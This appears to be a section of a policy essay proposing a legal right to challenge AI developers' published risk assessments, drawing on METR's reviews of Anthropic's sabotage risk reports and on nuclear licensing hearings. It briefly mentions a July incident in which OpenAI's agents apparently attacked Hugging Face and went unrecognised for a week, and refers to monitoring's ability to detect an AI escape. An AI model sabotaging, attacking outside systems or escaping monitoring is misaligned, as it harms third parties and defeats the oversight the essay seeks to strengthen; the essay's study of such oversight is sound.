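**Embedded evaluators.** In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Earlier reviews suggest what such evaluators might achieve. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the public couldn't and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated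 R&D" section*. After later reviewing the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the risk of AI models automating AI research, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version. An earlier review, METR (2025), led to several revisions of both the company's report and METR's own.

These reviews are the closest AI developers have come to the accountability gains seen at reactors. An outsider read a risk assessment, and the developer explained it and changed the text. But Anthropic answered voluntarily, and METR would have had no way to appeal if Anthropic had not answered.

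**Courts and legislators.** An injured person can sue for negligence, and the Illinois bill leaves that right intact. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court blamed the loss of a tugboat's cargo on the lack of a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but it was cheap compared with the cargo. A court could similarly fault an AI developer for not taking an inexpensive precaution, even if its rivals also neglected it. The plaintiff could demand documents and call experts, but usually only after someone had suffered harm. Hugging Face might have had a case in July, but someone worried about the next intrusion would not.

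Legislators can act before there is an injury. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on agent incidents on 30 September. Attention from legislators can be effective, as Udall's letters to the NRC were in the 1970s. But a committee can lose interest, and outsiders can't force it to reach a conclusion.

### Whether AI needs a hearing

A hearing process like the NRC's would be too slow for frontier AI. New York waited eight and a half years for its ruling on clean-up costs, and an AI developer would replace a disputed model many times in that period. Most other challengers to accident-mitigation analyses lost. The outside investigation at OpenAI, though limited, took about five weeks from the company's discovery to a published report.

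A hearing also requires a decision to contest, and American AI developers don't have to apply for a licence, so there is no licensing decision to contest. The Illinois bill requires large developers to register before operating in the state, but the state doesn't judge their safety when they register. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue.

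A new law could create a smaller right of challenge. An outsider would file a written objection to a specific claim in a published assessment, giving evidence and explaining how the objection could change the assessment's conclusion. The developer would have to answer publicly within, say, 30 days. If the answer was inadequate, a panel with access to the full assessment would have another 90 days to rule and would publish its reasons. If an objection depended on confidential material, the outsider's expert could read that material under a protective order, as parties to NRC hearings sometimes can.

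The procedure would work best for assumptions that a developer carries over from one model to the next, such as how well its monitoring detects an escape, because a ruling on one of these would still matter after the developer had replaced the model. The July incident would have given an objector good evidence about monitoring, since OpenAI took a week after the attack to recognise its own agents.

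Developers might respond by publishing vaguer assessments, with fewer claims to contest. The law would therefore have to specify what an assessment must contain, and let outsiders object to omissions as well as errors. Rivals and campaigners could file objections to cause delay, so developers should be able to keep operating a model while the panel considers an objection. The panel's main remedy would be to order a recalculation, as the NRC's commissioners did at Indian Point. Stopping an unsafe model would be a regulator's job, if a legislature gave it that power.
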